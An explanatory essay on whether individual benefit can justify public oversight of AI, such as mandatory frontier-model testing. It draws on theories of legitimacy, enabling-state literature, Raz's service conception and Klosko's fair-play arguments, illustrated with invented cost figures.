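# Can individual benefit justify AI oversight when the risks are shared and long-term?

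## What does it mean to justify AI oversight by individual benefit?

AI oversight means the public rules and bodies that test, restrict, inspect or penalise the development and use of AI systems. It makes people do or pay for things they might not have chosen, so governments have to defend it. A common defence is to show each citizen what they gain, which works much better for some rules than for others.

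Suppose a country lets people contest a bank's refusal to lend to them when an AI system made the decision. Each person who benefits can be identified. She knows the bank turned her down, and she may get the loan if a human reviewer finds an error. Now suppose the same country makes developers test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the testing works, it prevents a disaster or reduces its scale. Nobody can identify the people who would otherwise have died, so none of them learn that the rule protected them.

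Existing laws contain versions of both rules. An enabling state claims support by equipping individuals and communities to act for themselves. It can present the loan rule in those terms fairly easily, because the rule gives the applicant something to use. Justifying the testing rule by individual benefit is harder. It would require showing each person subject to the rule that he or she is better off with it, and it is far from obvious that anyone could do so. How much that matters depends on what a justification has to achieve, and therefore on what legitimacy is.

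### Legitimacy and the belief in it

Legitimacy, in the moral sense, is the right of an authority to make and enforce rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that philosophers disagree about how to define it more precisely. John Rawls asked when the state may use coercion, while Joseph Raz asked when its commands actually give people reasons to act. Rawls also thought that legitimacy demands less than justice does, so an unjust institution can still be legitimate. If he was right, a testing rule that distributed its burdens unfairly would not lose its claim to obedience for that reason alone.

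Sociologists have mostly used "legitimacy" in a different sense, to mean perceived legitimacy, the belief of the governed that those in power hold and use their power rightfully. For Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people living under it believe that it is, whether out of respect for tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. An institution can be perceived as legitimate without being legitimate, and vice versa. An AI regulator might have wide public trust while quietly doing favours for the firms it inspects, or work honestly within its powers while most of the public thinks it a sham.

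The political theorist Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, thought that Weber's definition of legitimacy as belief had been nearly disastrous for social science. If legitimacy were only belief, the communist regimes of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because their public relations were poor. For Beetham, power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, that those rules fit beliefs which rulers and ruled share, and that the ruled have done something their society counts as consent, such as voting or entering a contract. Researchers can check all this from the public record without asking people whether they "believe in" the regime. His example is the British electoral system, which in his view was losing legitimacy as its results drifted away from the votes cast. The British already believed in representation, so the damage was under way before the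 public acknowledged it. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could lose legitimacy while its poll ratings held steady, for example because the firms being tested had begun to write the tests. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites Beetham for the view that legitimacy is a widespread belief, which is the view Beetham set out to refute.

Individual benefit is an awkward basis for legitimacy. The political scientist Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, argues that an argument for legitimacy must establish a moral duty to obey even decisions that go against one's own preferences. The legal scholar Richard Fallon, quoted by Abiri (2024) in *Public Constitutional AI*, describes legitimacy as a belief that authority deserves obedience "for reasons not restricted to self-interest".

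A developer's position shows why they insist on this. Every developer may be better off if all of them test their models, because a disaster caused by one would bring public anger down on the rest. But each would do better still by skipping its own tests while its competitors comply. Self-interest therefore gives a developer reason both to want the rule and to break it. So anyone who defends oversight by individual benefit has to claim that the rule as a whole benefits people, and that the authority may therefore insist on it even when someone would gain more by disobeying.

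Beetham offers one possible link between individual benefit and legitimacy. He argues that consent binds people whatever their motive for giving it, so a voter who backs the testing rule purely for her own benefit still helps to make it legitimate. But the legitimacy comes from her vote, since a resident who gained exactly as much and had no vote would have conferred none.

### Participation, results and procedure

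Scharpf distinguishes two sources of democratic legitimacy, which he traces to Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from participation, meaning that binding decisions should originate in what citizens want. Output legitimacy comes from results, meaning that decisions should serve the common interest by dealing with problems that people cannot solve individually, through markets, or through voluntary cooperation. If a parliamentary majority wins an election on a promise to require model testing, the rule it passes has input legitimacy. The rule gains output legitimacy if testers then find that a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the developer fixes the model before release.

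Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, gave the name "throughput legitimacy" to the quality of the administration between the vote and the result. She judges it by how effective, accountable, transparent and open to outside groups the process is. An AI testing agency would earn it by publishing its methods, hearing critics as well as developers, and answering to a parliamentary committee for its mistakes. Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about European states and the European Union, so the AI examples extend their terms to a new subject.

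Output legitimacy differs from individual benefit. Scharpf's standard is the common interest of a whole constituency, which a policy can serve while leaving some members poorer. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026), a paper mostly about governments' own use of AI, describes a small laboratory experiment that illustrates the difference. Engel and his colleagues had participants earn money at a tedious task and pay 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. Participants could pay to replace a random choice of recipient with a vote. The more influence a vote gave them, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. But most of them also believed, correctly, that other people would pick recipients they found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly as a means to the result. That counts in favour of output over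 input legitimacy, at least among students with small sums at stake. It gives little support to individual benefit as a justification, since the result they were paying for was a donation to somebody else.

Abiri thinks social media is a warning that people can benefit personally from an institution and still question its authority. Platforms gave users far wider access and a much cheaper way to speak and organise, but the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Abiri illustrates this gap between usefulness and authority but doesn't measure it. Platforms also differ from a statutory testing agency, which a legislature has authorised from the start. Still, the example is hard to reconcile with the idea that benefits alone lead people to recognise an institution's authority.

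These sources of legitimacy can only partly substitute for one another. In the debates that Schmidt surveys, good results can make up for thin participation, and participation for mediocre results. She argues that good procedure cannot make up for a shortage of either, whereas biased or corrupt procedure discredits both. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, add that procedure is indispensable where results are indeterminate in the short term. A testing agency is in that situation because its successes are disasters that did not occur. For years the public may have little to judge it by except its conduct. On Schmidt's account conduct alone is not enough, so much of the agency's legitimacy would have to come from participation.

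Governments may also be unable to deliver the results their voters want. Scharpf's main concern in 1998 was that decisions in one country spill over into others and weaken every government's power to do so. A smaller country may well have no frontier AI developer. It can set conditions for the sale of models at home, but it cannot stop a model released elsewhere from causing harm within its borders.

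### Four defences of one rule

Suppose such a country has 10 million adults and requires independent testing of frontier models. The requirement costs each adult $50 a year in higher prices and later access, or $500 million in total. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

A minister defending the rule might tell voters that everyone gains because each adult receives protection worth more than $50 to them. This is the individual-benefit justification. It is very demanding, since it fails if the protection is worth only $10 to even one adult.

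She might say instead that the protection is worth more than the $500 million it costs when one adds up its value to everybody. This argument still relies on benefits to individuals, but the total can exceed the cost however unevenly those benefits are distributed.

Or she might give a collective justification by appealing to a shared good, such as public safety or the country's right to decide together how much risk to run. Someone who objects that his own share of that safety is worth less than $50 has not yet answered this justification, because it does not depend on how much he benefits individually.

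Lastly, she might argue that testing keeps institutions working. A state whose own staff can examine a frontier model does not have to rely on the developer's account of what it can do. This justification is structural and could be sound even in a year when no citizen's prospects measurably improved.

Politicians confuse these claims, most easily when they go from the claim about the total to the claim about everyone. An example with three of the 10 million adults shows the mistake. The protection column lists the most each of them would pay for the protection the rule provides.

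| | Protection, per year | Cost, per year | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, aged 30 | $150 | $50 | +$100 |
| Ben, aged 55 | $70 | $50 | +$20 |
| Carla, aged 88 | $10 | $50 | −$40 |
| All three | $230 | $150 | +$80 |

The total gain exceeds the cost by $80, and Carla is $40 worse off.

Economists have argued about cases like Carla's since the 1930s. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* traces the modern debate to an exchange about Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain. Roy Harrod had argued that saying the community gained more than the landlords lost requires treating the people affected as equal in some sense. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that no such comparison was necessary. He proposed that a change is an improvement if the gainers could more than compensate the losers. Ana could give Carla $45 and still be $55 ahead, so the testing rule passes.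 If Ana does pay, all three gain, which economists call a Pareto improvement. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* notes that such a reform would win unanimous support. But John Hicks, who developed the test alongside Kaldor, did not recommend that the payment always be made, and without it Carla is worse off even though the rule passes.

The payment would also be hard to arrange in a country of 10 million. The government cannot tell how much the protection is worth to each adult, and once it offers compensation, everyone has a reason to claim to be in Carla's position.

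Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, suggests that the more important the interests a policy damages, the stronger the justification it needs. He was answering Giandomenico Majone, who had argued that efficient regulation raises general welfare without hurting significant interests, and so needs no separate democratic mandate. Scharpf replied that opening up monopoly services may have helped consumers but destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs, and that any regulation of competition creates winners and losers among the competitors. By his standard, Carla's $40 needs fairly little justification. A small developer driven out of business by the cost of testing has a much stronger complaint, and the rule applies to it directly.

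The loan rule also leaves some people worse off, even though we can name someone who benefits from it. Banks will pass on the cost of human reviewers to all their borrowers, including those who are never refused a loan.

"Better off" also needs a point of comparison. Writing about treaties, Scharpf argues that reasonable voters cannot expect the outcome they would like best, only one that improves on having no agreement. By this standard, Ben cannot reject the testing rule just because he can imagine a version that costs $30, but he can reject it if he would be better off with no testing at all. This baseline is the more generous one for the minister, but Carla's case still disproves the claim that everyone gains.

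Appealing to a shared good raises its own problem. If a majority imposes the testing rule on Carla for the sake of the country's safety, someone has to explain why the majority's decision binds her. Scharpf argues that participation alone can justify majority rule only where the majority gives weight to the minority's welfare, and he thinks this requires a strong sense of common identity, which only some countries have.

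### Diffuse risk and long-horizon risk

It is hard to show that each person benefits from oversight when a risk is diffuse, meaning that it falls on so many people that each one's share is small, or that nobody can name a victim in advance. The harm may be small for everyone, as when shops' pricing software learns to keep prices slightly too high and each customer loses a few cents. It may also be severe for a few people who can't be identified beforehand. If AI tools make fraud cheap and 1,000 of a country's 10 million adults lose their savings this year, each adult faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a victim, and nobody knows in advance who the victims will be.

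A long-horizon risk is one whose harm would mostly come decades later, partly to people not yet born. Many of the gravest worries about AI involve risks that are both diffuse and long-horizon, but either can occur alone. The fraud is diffuse but happens within the year. A risk can also be long-horizon without being diffuse. Suppose forty patients receive a gene therapy designed by an AI system, and a flaw in it appears only thirty years later, in them and in the children they have had since. At the time of treatment, the clinic knows who the patients are and whose children would be affected, and each of these people faces a large risk.

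The difference affects what an individual-benefit justification can achieve. When a risk is diffuse but near, everyone who bears the burden of protection also gets some of the benefit, and the dispute is over whether such a small share justifies the burden. When the harm is decades away, some of the people who bear the burden will die before the harm could occur, and some of the people it protects have not yet been born.

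The testing rule may face either problem or both, depending on what the tests are meant to catch. A model that helps someone make a pathogen could cause harm within months of release, when Carla is as exposed as Ana. If the danger is a flaw that surfaces only after people have relied on such systems for a generation, Ana may live to see it but Carla will not, so Carla's $50 goes toward protecting people who live after her.

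## What does an enabling state offer each citizen, and how is that meant to earn support?

Carla, aged 88, gains nothing from an AI testing rule that prevents a disaster thirty years from now. But the government that makes the rule may also pay her pension, run her clinic and repair her street. If it does these things well, she may come to trust it and therefore accept the testing rule. Individual benefit would then support AI oversight indirectly, because the state as a whole would leave Carla better off even if the rule itself did not.

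The literature on the enabling state contains most of the parts of this argument. It is mainly about welfare and public services, and its writers disagree about whether an enabling state is a good thing.

### From public to private provision

In *The Enabling State*, the social-welfare scholar Gilbert (1999) used the term for a change he saw under way in most rich countries, which he summarised as "public support for private responsibility". "Private" here covers individuals, firms and voluntary organisations. An enabling state helps people into work, attaches conditions to what it gives them, and gets others to provide much of the rest, whereas a conventional welfare state delivers services to citizens as a right. Gilbert attributed the change to ageing populations, capital that could move to wherever costs were low, a growing belief that benefits discouraged work, and the prestige markets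 had gained from the collapse of the Soviet bloc.

In *The "Enabling State?" from Public to Private Responsibility for Social Protection*, Gilbert (2005) listed five ways governments make this shift. Three bring in private money: tax incentives, user fees, and laws that require someone other than the government to pay. The other two bring in private providers, by giving people cash or vouchers to spend or by contracting with outside agencies for services.

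*Social welfare trends in western societies* (Gilbert, 2015) gives examples of most of these. Half of the American civilian labour force has tax-favoured workplace pensions. The Netherlands made employers pay at least 70% of a sick worker's wages, for six weeks from 1994 and for a year from 1996. Vouchers fund the schooling of about 12% of Swedish pupils. In Britain, private contractors' share of public spending on personal social services rose from 11% in 1979 to 34% in 1996. Gilbert's 2015 list drops fees and adds schemes in which private investors pay for a programme and the government repays them, with a profit, only if the programme works.

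Gilbert's account is mostly descriptive, but he was uneasy about the change. He subtitled his book on the subject *The Silent Surrender of Public Responsibility*, and he warned in 2005 that governments intent on efficiency could lose sight of the public purpose of social protection. He also thought the change was altering what holds a society together. Receiving help as citizens ties people to the nation, and weakening their right to that help weakens the tie. Help that comes through an employer, a charity or a family strengthens their attachment to those smaller groups. If he is right, this kind of enabling state gives people benefits while weakening their attachment to the government that pays for them.

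How far the surrender has gone is open to dispute. Pavolini and Seeleib-Kaiser (2016) note that scholars who compare welfare states have found gradual change along established lines. Gilbert's figures are more consistent with that finding than with his subtitle. Governments still usually finance more than 90% of the cost of social benefits, and their spending per head kept rising after 1980. The bigger change has been in who delivers the services, which matters a good deal if governments want credit for them.

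### The enabling state as a programme

The Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation, took up the term in 2012 and recommended an enabling state, which Gilbert had worried about, though the Trust may have meant something different by it. In *The Enabling State*, Elvidge (2012) wanted government to keep providing the public services it provides well and also to build up what families and communities can do for themselves. He thought that replacing the state with private firms would not be enough. He argued that the welfare state had served most people well but had failed the same disadvantaged minority for decades. For example, about one in five young people did not reach even a minimum acceptable level of education.

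*A route map to an Enabling State* (Elvidge, 2014) sets out eight steps for government. It should first drop practices that stop people running their own lives, and then make clear that it wants them to do so. It should help people to help each other, and help them to do more, for instance by handing over land and buildings. It should also give them rights, such as a community's right to buy a local asset. Finally, it should make enabling the norm in new policy, invest extra in disadvantaged communities, and focus on wellbeing rather than process. Community ownership can be extensive, as in Scotland, where community organisations owned nearly 76,000 assets worth about £1.45 billion, according to an estimate Elvidge cites.

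The loan rule would fit easily among these rights. The testing rule does not clearly fit any of the eight steps, although the Trust counts a move from crisis management to prevention as one sign of an enabling state.

Some of the people Elvidge consulted feared that politicians would use his ideas as cover for spending cuts, turning the programme into the retreat that Gilbert described. He replied that the programme needed a strong public sector. Five years later, *The Enabling State* (Wallace, Brotchie and Ormston, 2019) reviewed progress in the four parts of the UK and found the gap between ambition and practice as wide as ever. It rated Wales highest on prevention, because a 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. Elsewhere, governments praised prevention but cut it. Central government's budget for public health fell by £600 million between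 2015–16 and 2019–20, and youth clubs, parks and libraries lost out to front-line services. This record is discouraging for anyone who hopes to defend AI testing as part of an enabling state.

The newest version is Meyer's *The Capability State* (2026), an essay for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German social-democratic foundation. Meyer wants the state to build three capabilities that strengthen one another. State capability is the government's ability to deliver what it promises. Personal capability is a person's real freedom to shape their life, which requires health, education and enough security to take a risk such as leaving a bad job to retrain. Community capability is people's ability to act together and to feel that they belong.

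Meyer rejects much of the enabling state that Gilbert predicted, in which conditions and sanctions push people towards work. Meyer thinks a generous safety net leaves people free to move, and that reformers in the 1990s and 2000s were wrong to treat income support as passive. He also wants citizens to stop asking "What can the state do for me?" and to take part in governing. His programme offers individuals a great deal, but he does not want their loyalty to depend on what they receive.

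### From a good service to an accepted rule

Together, these programmes imply a chain of cause and effect: the state equips a person, she uses what it offers, sees that she has gained, credits the state, comes to trust it, and accepts its rules. Suppose Ana has just had a baby, and her government records the birth and starts paying child benefit without waiting for her to apply.

The government can equip Ana in this way only if departments share records and officials have the money and freedom to change how they work. Elvidge calls the usual obstacle "implementation deficit disorder", meaning that politicians and managers know what change they want but fail to carry it out.

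Ana then has to use the service. An automatic payment requires no effort from her, but most services require some. Meyer notes that complicated forms are hardest on the people who most need help, and that insecurity uses up the attention they need for planning. Distrust also discourages people from using services. In his example of vaccination, people who find the health system reliable are more likely to follow its advice, which improves results and strengthens the case for public provision, while people who find it unreliable trust it less and comply less. So the citizens a government most needs to win over may be the least likely to try a service that could give them reason to trust it.

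A citizen must also notice that she is better off, which depends on what she expected. Wallace and colleagues report a poll in which 51% of respondents in Scotland said they had too little control over public services, compared with 36% in Northern Ireland. Yet Scotland had many schemes for involving people in the design of their own services, while Northern Ireland had few. The Scottish schemes may have raised expectations faster than they gave people control, or people in Northern Ireland may have learnt to want less, which Meyer discusses as adaptive preferences. Two countries are too few to settle whether enabling policies make people feel enabled, but this comparison doesn't support the idea that they do.

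The link between seeing a gain and crediting the state for it looks especially weak, because enabling states often work through someone else. An American worker whose pension grows faster because of a tax break may well thank her employer, and a Swedish parent with a voucher may thank the school. Carnegie's version has the same difficulty, since a community that buys and runs its own land has good reason to credit itself. Elvidge found that people who take on such work believe they get better results than government would. That belief may be very good for their wellbeing, but it is unlikely to make them grateful to the state.

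These writers disagree most about whether good services lead to trust. King's College London's *The catalytic state* (2024) takes the hopeful view that the public can tell which governments deliver and trusts them accordingly. IPPR, a British think tank, argues in *The legitimacy trap* that the state faces a crisis of legitimacy, not just delivery, so governments must also bring people together around shared identities.

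Meyer takes a position between the two. He thinks that trust cannot recover unless governments keep their promises, and that good delivery can deepen existing trust but cannot create it from nothing. In his view, the underlying trust comes from people's experience of living together, being able to rely on one another and having opportunities. He cites Chile, where anti-state populism spread even though the country had long been regarded as the most efficient in Latin America. Chile is an awkward example, though, because he blames this partly on bureaucratic bottlenecks, which are themselves a failure of delivery.

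Acceptance of the rules is the last link in the chain, and how much trust it needs depends on how much the rules demand. Ordinary goodwill may be enough for Ana's $50 a year, but a developer that has to hold back a model for six months needs more. According to Meyer, people comply at great personal sacrifice only if they have the underlying kind of trust, which the state's performance does not produce by itself. Moreover, the chain produces only perceived legitimacy.

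Losses also build up across the links, so most of the population can drop out even when no single link is very weak. If four people in five passed each of the five links after the first, only about a third would reach the end (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The four-in-five rate is invented, and people who already trust the state will pass most of the links more easily than others.

### Useful AI as a source of trust

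Meyer applies this reasoning to AI. He complains that people use good digital tools everywhere except when they deal with the state, which makes government look outdated and weakens their relationship with it. He wants services that follow life events, as Ana's child benefit does, so that nobody has to know which ministry is responsible for what. AI would first keep existing procedures going while a generation of officials retires. Meyer cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that the German public sector will be short of at least a million skilled workers by 2030. Later, AI would help officials use large amounts of data to decide on policy. He also expects digital tools to take over tedious paperwork, so that staff have more time to listen and advise.

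Collins (2026) makes a similar case in *Keynote speech by Hon Judith Collins KC at TechLaw.Fest 2026*, drawing on her time as the minister in charge of New Zealand's digital government and public service. She now heads the country's Law Commission. She said that citizens experience government when it approves a permit, pays a benefit or renews a passport. She argued that if AI can help do this faster, more accurately and more fairly, governments have a responsibility to consider it, and AI could become a tool for renewing trust.

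Collins argues that speed is not enough, because citizens often cannot opt out of government the way customers can drop a product. She adds that people are less likely to accept even a favourable decision if they think the process was arbitrary or hidden. They therefore need to know who authorised a system, what it is for, what data it uses, who answers for its results, how anyone can be sure it is accurate and fair, and how to challenge it.

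Two of Collins's cases show how a state can lose public support. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government pursued welfare recipients for debts based on automated assumptions, without an adequate legal basis or a practical way for people to contest the claims. Thousands marched in London against a British plan to make digital ID compulsory for right-to-work checks, though the ID might well have been convenient. The government reportedly dropped the compulsion. Collins concludes that people resist even an efficient system when they see it as compulsory, centralising or careless of their liberties.

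Collins cites Singapore as evidence that performance builds trust. The Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, puts trust in government there at 76%, up from about 70% before the pandemic. This rise is consistent with her view but does not establish it. She attributes weaker trust in other democracies partly to living costs, polarisation and misinformation, so trust evidently changes for reasons that have little to do with how quickly a government issues permits. The Singapore figures also do not separate the effect of AI from that of everything else the government did.

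Meyer is more doubtful about what technology can do alone. He thinks Estonia, which he calls the first fully digital state, is discovering that efficiency can create emotional distance and that a system technically open to everyone can still exclude some people. Albania has experimented with a virtual AI minister, which he considers hollow without the political will to tackle corruption and inequality. He discusses both cases briefly and gives no figures. Estonia's services work but have not made everyone feel closer to the state, while in Albania it is doubtful whether the technology has given citizens anything they lacked.

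### Using AI and overseeing it

Even if all this succeeds, support for the state's own use of AI does not imply support for its oversight of AI companies. Ana may come to like the way her government uses AI, but she has learnt only that it can pay child benefit on time. That does not show that it can tell whether a frontier model would help someone make a pathogen, or that it should be able to delay the model's release. She could reasonably welcome the payments and oppose the testing, particularly if she enjoys the developer's products. Conversely, someone who marched against digital ID because she distrusts concentrated power may want strict rules for AI companies for the same reason.

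The two can even conflict. If a government runs its benefit payments on a developer's model, a regulator that orders the model off the market may stop the payments as well. The more people like the service, the harder it becomes to give that order. Meyer sees part of this danger and wants public bodies to control the AI they use, using free and open-source software to help prevent suppliers from locking them in. Collins asks governments to scrutinise their suppliers and to keep the ability to pause an AI system or fall back on something else. Both treat the state as a customer, but a government that can do without a model is also freer to regulate its maker.

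Meyer accepts that most rules for private companies have good reasons behind them, but thinks that in sufficient number and detail they often stop anything from getting done. A testing requirement would add to their number. Yet he also sees an urgent need to protect online public debate from algorithmic manipulation by companies that pursue profit and political aims, because democracy depends on healthy debate. This is the closest he comes to AI oversight, and here he appeals to a shared good and says little about what each citizen gains.

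Public purchasing is one way to connect the use of AI with oversight. A health service can refuse to buy any AI system that has not passed independent tests, so its patients benefit from testing in a way they can easily understand. A large enough buyer might also lead developers to test more of what they sell. But purchasing rules don't cover models that no public body buys, and a person who wants to make a pathogen can use one of those.

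## When does benefiting people give an authority the right to rule them?

Carla may trust a government that runs her clinic well, but her trust does not give it the right to charge her $50 a year for AI testing. Philosophers have tried to derive such a right from benefit in two main ways. On one theory, an authority may rule people when obeying it helps them do what they already ought to do. On the other, people who gain from a joint effort owe their share of the cost. Both theories are decades old and don't address AI, so applying them to the testing rule is an inference.

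### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called the first theory the "service conception" of authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz says it addresses how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, explains that a legitimate order gives a person a reason to act and also requires her to set aside some of her reasons for doing otherwise. Suppose the testing agency orders a developer to hold back a model. If the agency has authority, the developer should follow the order rather than weigh it against its own opinion that the model is harmless.

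The dependence thesis, one of three main conditions in Raz's theory, requires an authority to base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people it commands. An agency violates this condition by holding back a foreign model so that a domestic firm can catch up, even if the model later turns out to be dangerous.

The normal justification thesis requires that people act on their reasons better if they follow the authority than if they don't. The independence condition limits that authority to matters where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. Raz thought that people partly create their own lives through the projects and relationships they choose. So an official who could reliably choose a better husband for Ana than she could would still have no authority to choose for her.

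Despite the word "service", an authority can pass Raz's test without making its subjects better off, because the reasons he has in mind include moral ones, such as duties to protect other people's interests. Carla gets only $10 of protection for her $50. But she may have a duty to bear a small cost to help prevent a disaster that would kill younger people, and if the testing rule is the best way for her to fulfil it, the rule can pass the test while leaving her $40 worse off. A rule could also make everybody richer and still fail the test because it interferes in something people should decide for themselves.

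### Three people and the testing rule

As it stands, the testing rule binds only developers. To see how Raz's theory applies to the public, suppose the rule also forbids anyone from sharing a copy of a frontier model that has not been through the tests.

Ana has a copy of such a model and wonders whether to share it. She has a strong reason not to help a stranger make a pathogen, but she can't tell whether sharing this model would do that. If the agency is competent, she will act on that reason far more reliably by obeying its rule than by guessing. Because the danger falls mainly on other people, it also isn't especially valuable for her to decide for herself, so the rule has authority over her.

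Daniel, an engineer, has spent a year working on the model and may understand it better than the agency's testers. If he is the better judge, Raz would accept that the rule may have no authority over him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) explains that Raz thinks the law's authority is piecemeal, so a law can bind one person and not another.

He might easily be wrong about that, though. Suppose, for illustration, that the agency judges 90% of models correctly. Half of all engineers judge their own models correctly 95% of the time, and the other half only 75% of the time, because they are too close to their work or influenced by their share options. An engineer who can't tell which half he is in can expect to be right 85% of the time, so he should defer to the agency. Even if Daniel judges his own model perfectly, he may still need a common rule, because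 without one his firm is under pressure to release early, before a competitor does.

Elena thinks the danger is science fiction. For Raz, whether someone has a reason to act generally depends on the facts, not on their beliefs. So the rule can bind Elena despite her doubts if the danger is real, but if it isn't, this argument for the rule fails for everyone, including people who are frightened.

In his 2006 restatement, Raz added that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects, meaning that a reasonable inquiry would establish it. Kirby asks whether Elena must also believe that the agency is legitimate, and finds passages in Raz that support either answer. Kirby concludes that Raz has to choose. If she must believe it, she can escape the rule by sincerely doubting it. If she need not, Raz can't also claim that people who obey an authority are still relying on their own judgement.

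In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani uses this same requirement to criticize the theory, doubting that people can form reliable beliefs about whether an authority meets Raz's conditions. An AI testing agency would be a hard case, since people can't see the disasters it prevents and it has to keep secret the tests that would help people make weapons. If Raz is right about knowability, the agency's authority, and not only its reputation, may depend on letting qualified outsiders check its work.

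An agency that met every condition might still seem to lack the right to rule. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz offers reasons of the wrong kind. Elena might well act better if she treated the agency as an authority, which gives her a reason to follow its advice but doesn't explain why the agency may demand that she obey. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test of whether a democracy is legitimate. For example, a foreign university might test models slightly better than the national agency does. People would then do better to follow the university, but nobody in the country gave it any power.

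Raz knew of the complaint that he had overlooked a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, and considered whether consent or membership of a community could create one. According to Kirby, Raz gave consent only a marginal role. It can give a government the right to rule if that government nearly meets the other conditions, but it cannot replace them.

### Owing a share

The fair-play argument does rest on a bond, but one among the people who share a burden. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls adopted this principle as the "duty of fair play". If Ana pays her $50 for testing and Ben is safer as a result, he would take advantage of her by refusing to pay his. He owes the money to her and the other contributors,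 and the state collects it on their behalf.

Robert Nozick thought this would let people impose obligations on one another far too easily. In his best-known example, your 364 neighbours set up a public-address system, and each gives up a day to run it, playing music and telling stories. You have enjoyed listening. Nozick argued that you still don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, because people can't simply give you a benefit and then demand something in return.

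Rawls himself limited the duty to those who voluntarily accept the benefits. This limit would exclude most of what governments provide, including national defence and clean air, because people receive these whether they want them or not. It would exclude a lower risk of an AI disaster for the same reason.

Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, replied that Nozick's example works only because the benefit is trivial. Suppose you live in a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre everyone in it, so the inhabitants organise compulsory military service. If you stay at home while the others protect you, you are plainly a free rider, even though you never asked them to. In another of Klosko's examples, which is closer to AI, car exhaust is making the air in a territory hard to breathe, so the residents restrict driving and require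 everyone to modify their cars. A driver who ignores the rules adds to the pollution while breathing air that is cleaner because others follow them.

Klosko concludes that people can have a duty to contribute their share toward a good they can't refuse, if three conditions are met. The good must be worth the effort of providing it. It must be "presumptively beneficial", meaning we can assume everybody needs it for an acceptable life. The scheme must also distribute its benefits and burdens fairly.

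### Does a lower risk from AI qualify?

Klosko applies the first condition to the community as a whole, so Carla's loss does not defeat the testing rule if the total benefit is large enough. But because being forced to comply is itself a burden, he requires that the benefits obviously outweigh the costs, and the duty lapses when the two are close. The benefit of testing depends on how likely a disaster is and how much the tests reduce that likelihood, and specialists disagree widely about both. The benefit may be very large, but it is difficult to show that it obviously outweighs the costs.

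A scheme also needs a reasonable chance of working. Klosko discusses ancient Melos, whose citizens chose to resist an overwhelming Athenian force. He thinks no individual Melian had a duty to join the resistance, because "hopeless causes require volunteers". A small country that cannot stop a dangerous model released abroad may be in a similar, though less hopeless, position. Its tests could still do some good, but the less they can achieve, the weaker Ben's duty to pay for them.

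Whether lower AI risk is indispensable depends partly on how one describes it. Physical security is Klosko's clearest example of something everyone needs, and protection against an engineered epidemic is surely a form of it. But suppose the tests cut the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Ben could lead an acceptable life at either level of risk. An army raises the same difficulty, since few people's lives depend on one more battalion, yet Klosko counts defence as a whole as indispensable. It seems fair to treat AI oversight the same way, so the case for having some testing is stronger than the case for any additional test. Stopping shops' software from overcharging people by a few cents would not count as indispensable on its own.

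Klosko also argues that a scheme that provides something indispensable, such as security, may add benefits people could do without, such as roads or parks. An objector then has to show that the whole package no longer benefits him or is no longer fair. This would help the minister with Carla. Testing may burden her more than it benefits her, but the same state provides her with police and armed forces, and the whole package may well benefit her overall. The minister would not have to hope that she is grateful for her clinic, because on this argument she has a duty whether or not she feels gratitude.

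Klosko thinks this argument works less well when the extra burden is a specific task, such as sweeping the streets, because such a burden is easy to separate from the rest and tends to disrupt people's lives. A developer told to spend six months testing faces that kind of burden. But the risk that its product may kill people gives the developer a more direct reason to comply. That reason doesn't depend on the developer benefiting, just as someone who poisons a neighbour's air has to stop even if he gets nothing in return.

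The third condition, fairness, is hardest to meet across borders and generations. If the country in our example does have a frontier developer, 10 million adults pay for tests that protect billions of people elsewhere. Klosko sets such spillovers aside by defining the community as those who benefit directly, but with frontier AI that could be almost everyone. Long-term risks are harder still, because Hart's principle obliges people who have gained from the restraint of others, and Carla gains nothing from the restraint of people who haven't been born, even though they gain from hers. So she can owe a share of protection against a near danger, but the argument for protection against a distant one has to rely on the package.

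Klosko's conditions have made the principle more plausible but limit its use. Taylor (2021) observes in *Political Obligations and Public Goods* that the principle's defenders answered objections such as Nozick's by restricting where it applies, which reduces what it can justify.

A person can also owe something without owing obedience. Ben might accept that he should repay the people who make him safer, but prefer to do it by giving $50 to a research charity. There is a good reason to require compliance from developers, since a donation does not make an untested model any safer. It is less clear why Ben may not choose how to pay, except that a scheme with 10 million contributors could hardly function if they all did.

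### Refusing protection

Elena might say that she owes nothing because she doesn't want to be protected from a danger she thinks is imaginary. Klosko discusses this kind of refusal in a later article, *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*. In his example, Beth will die without a kidney transplant. A group of people who have agreed to donate organs to one another offers her a kidney, and she refuses. The doctors sedate her and transplant it anyway. She owes the group nothing, even though the kidney saves her life. In another version, Beth wants the kidney and knows that the doctors will ignore what she says. She does owe her share in this case, because she refuses only to avoid giving anything in return.

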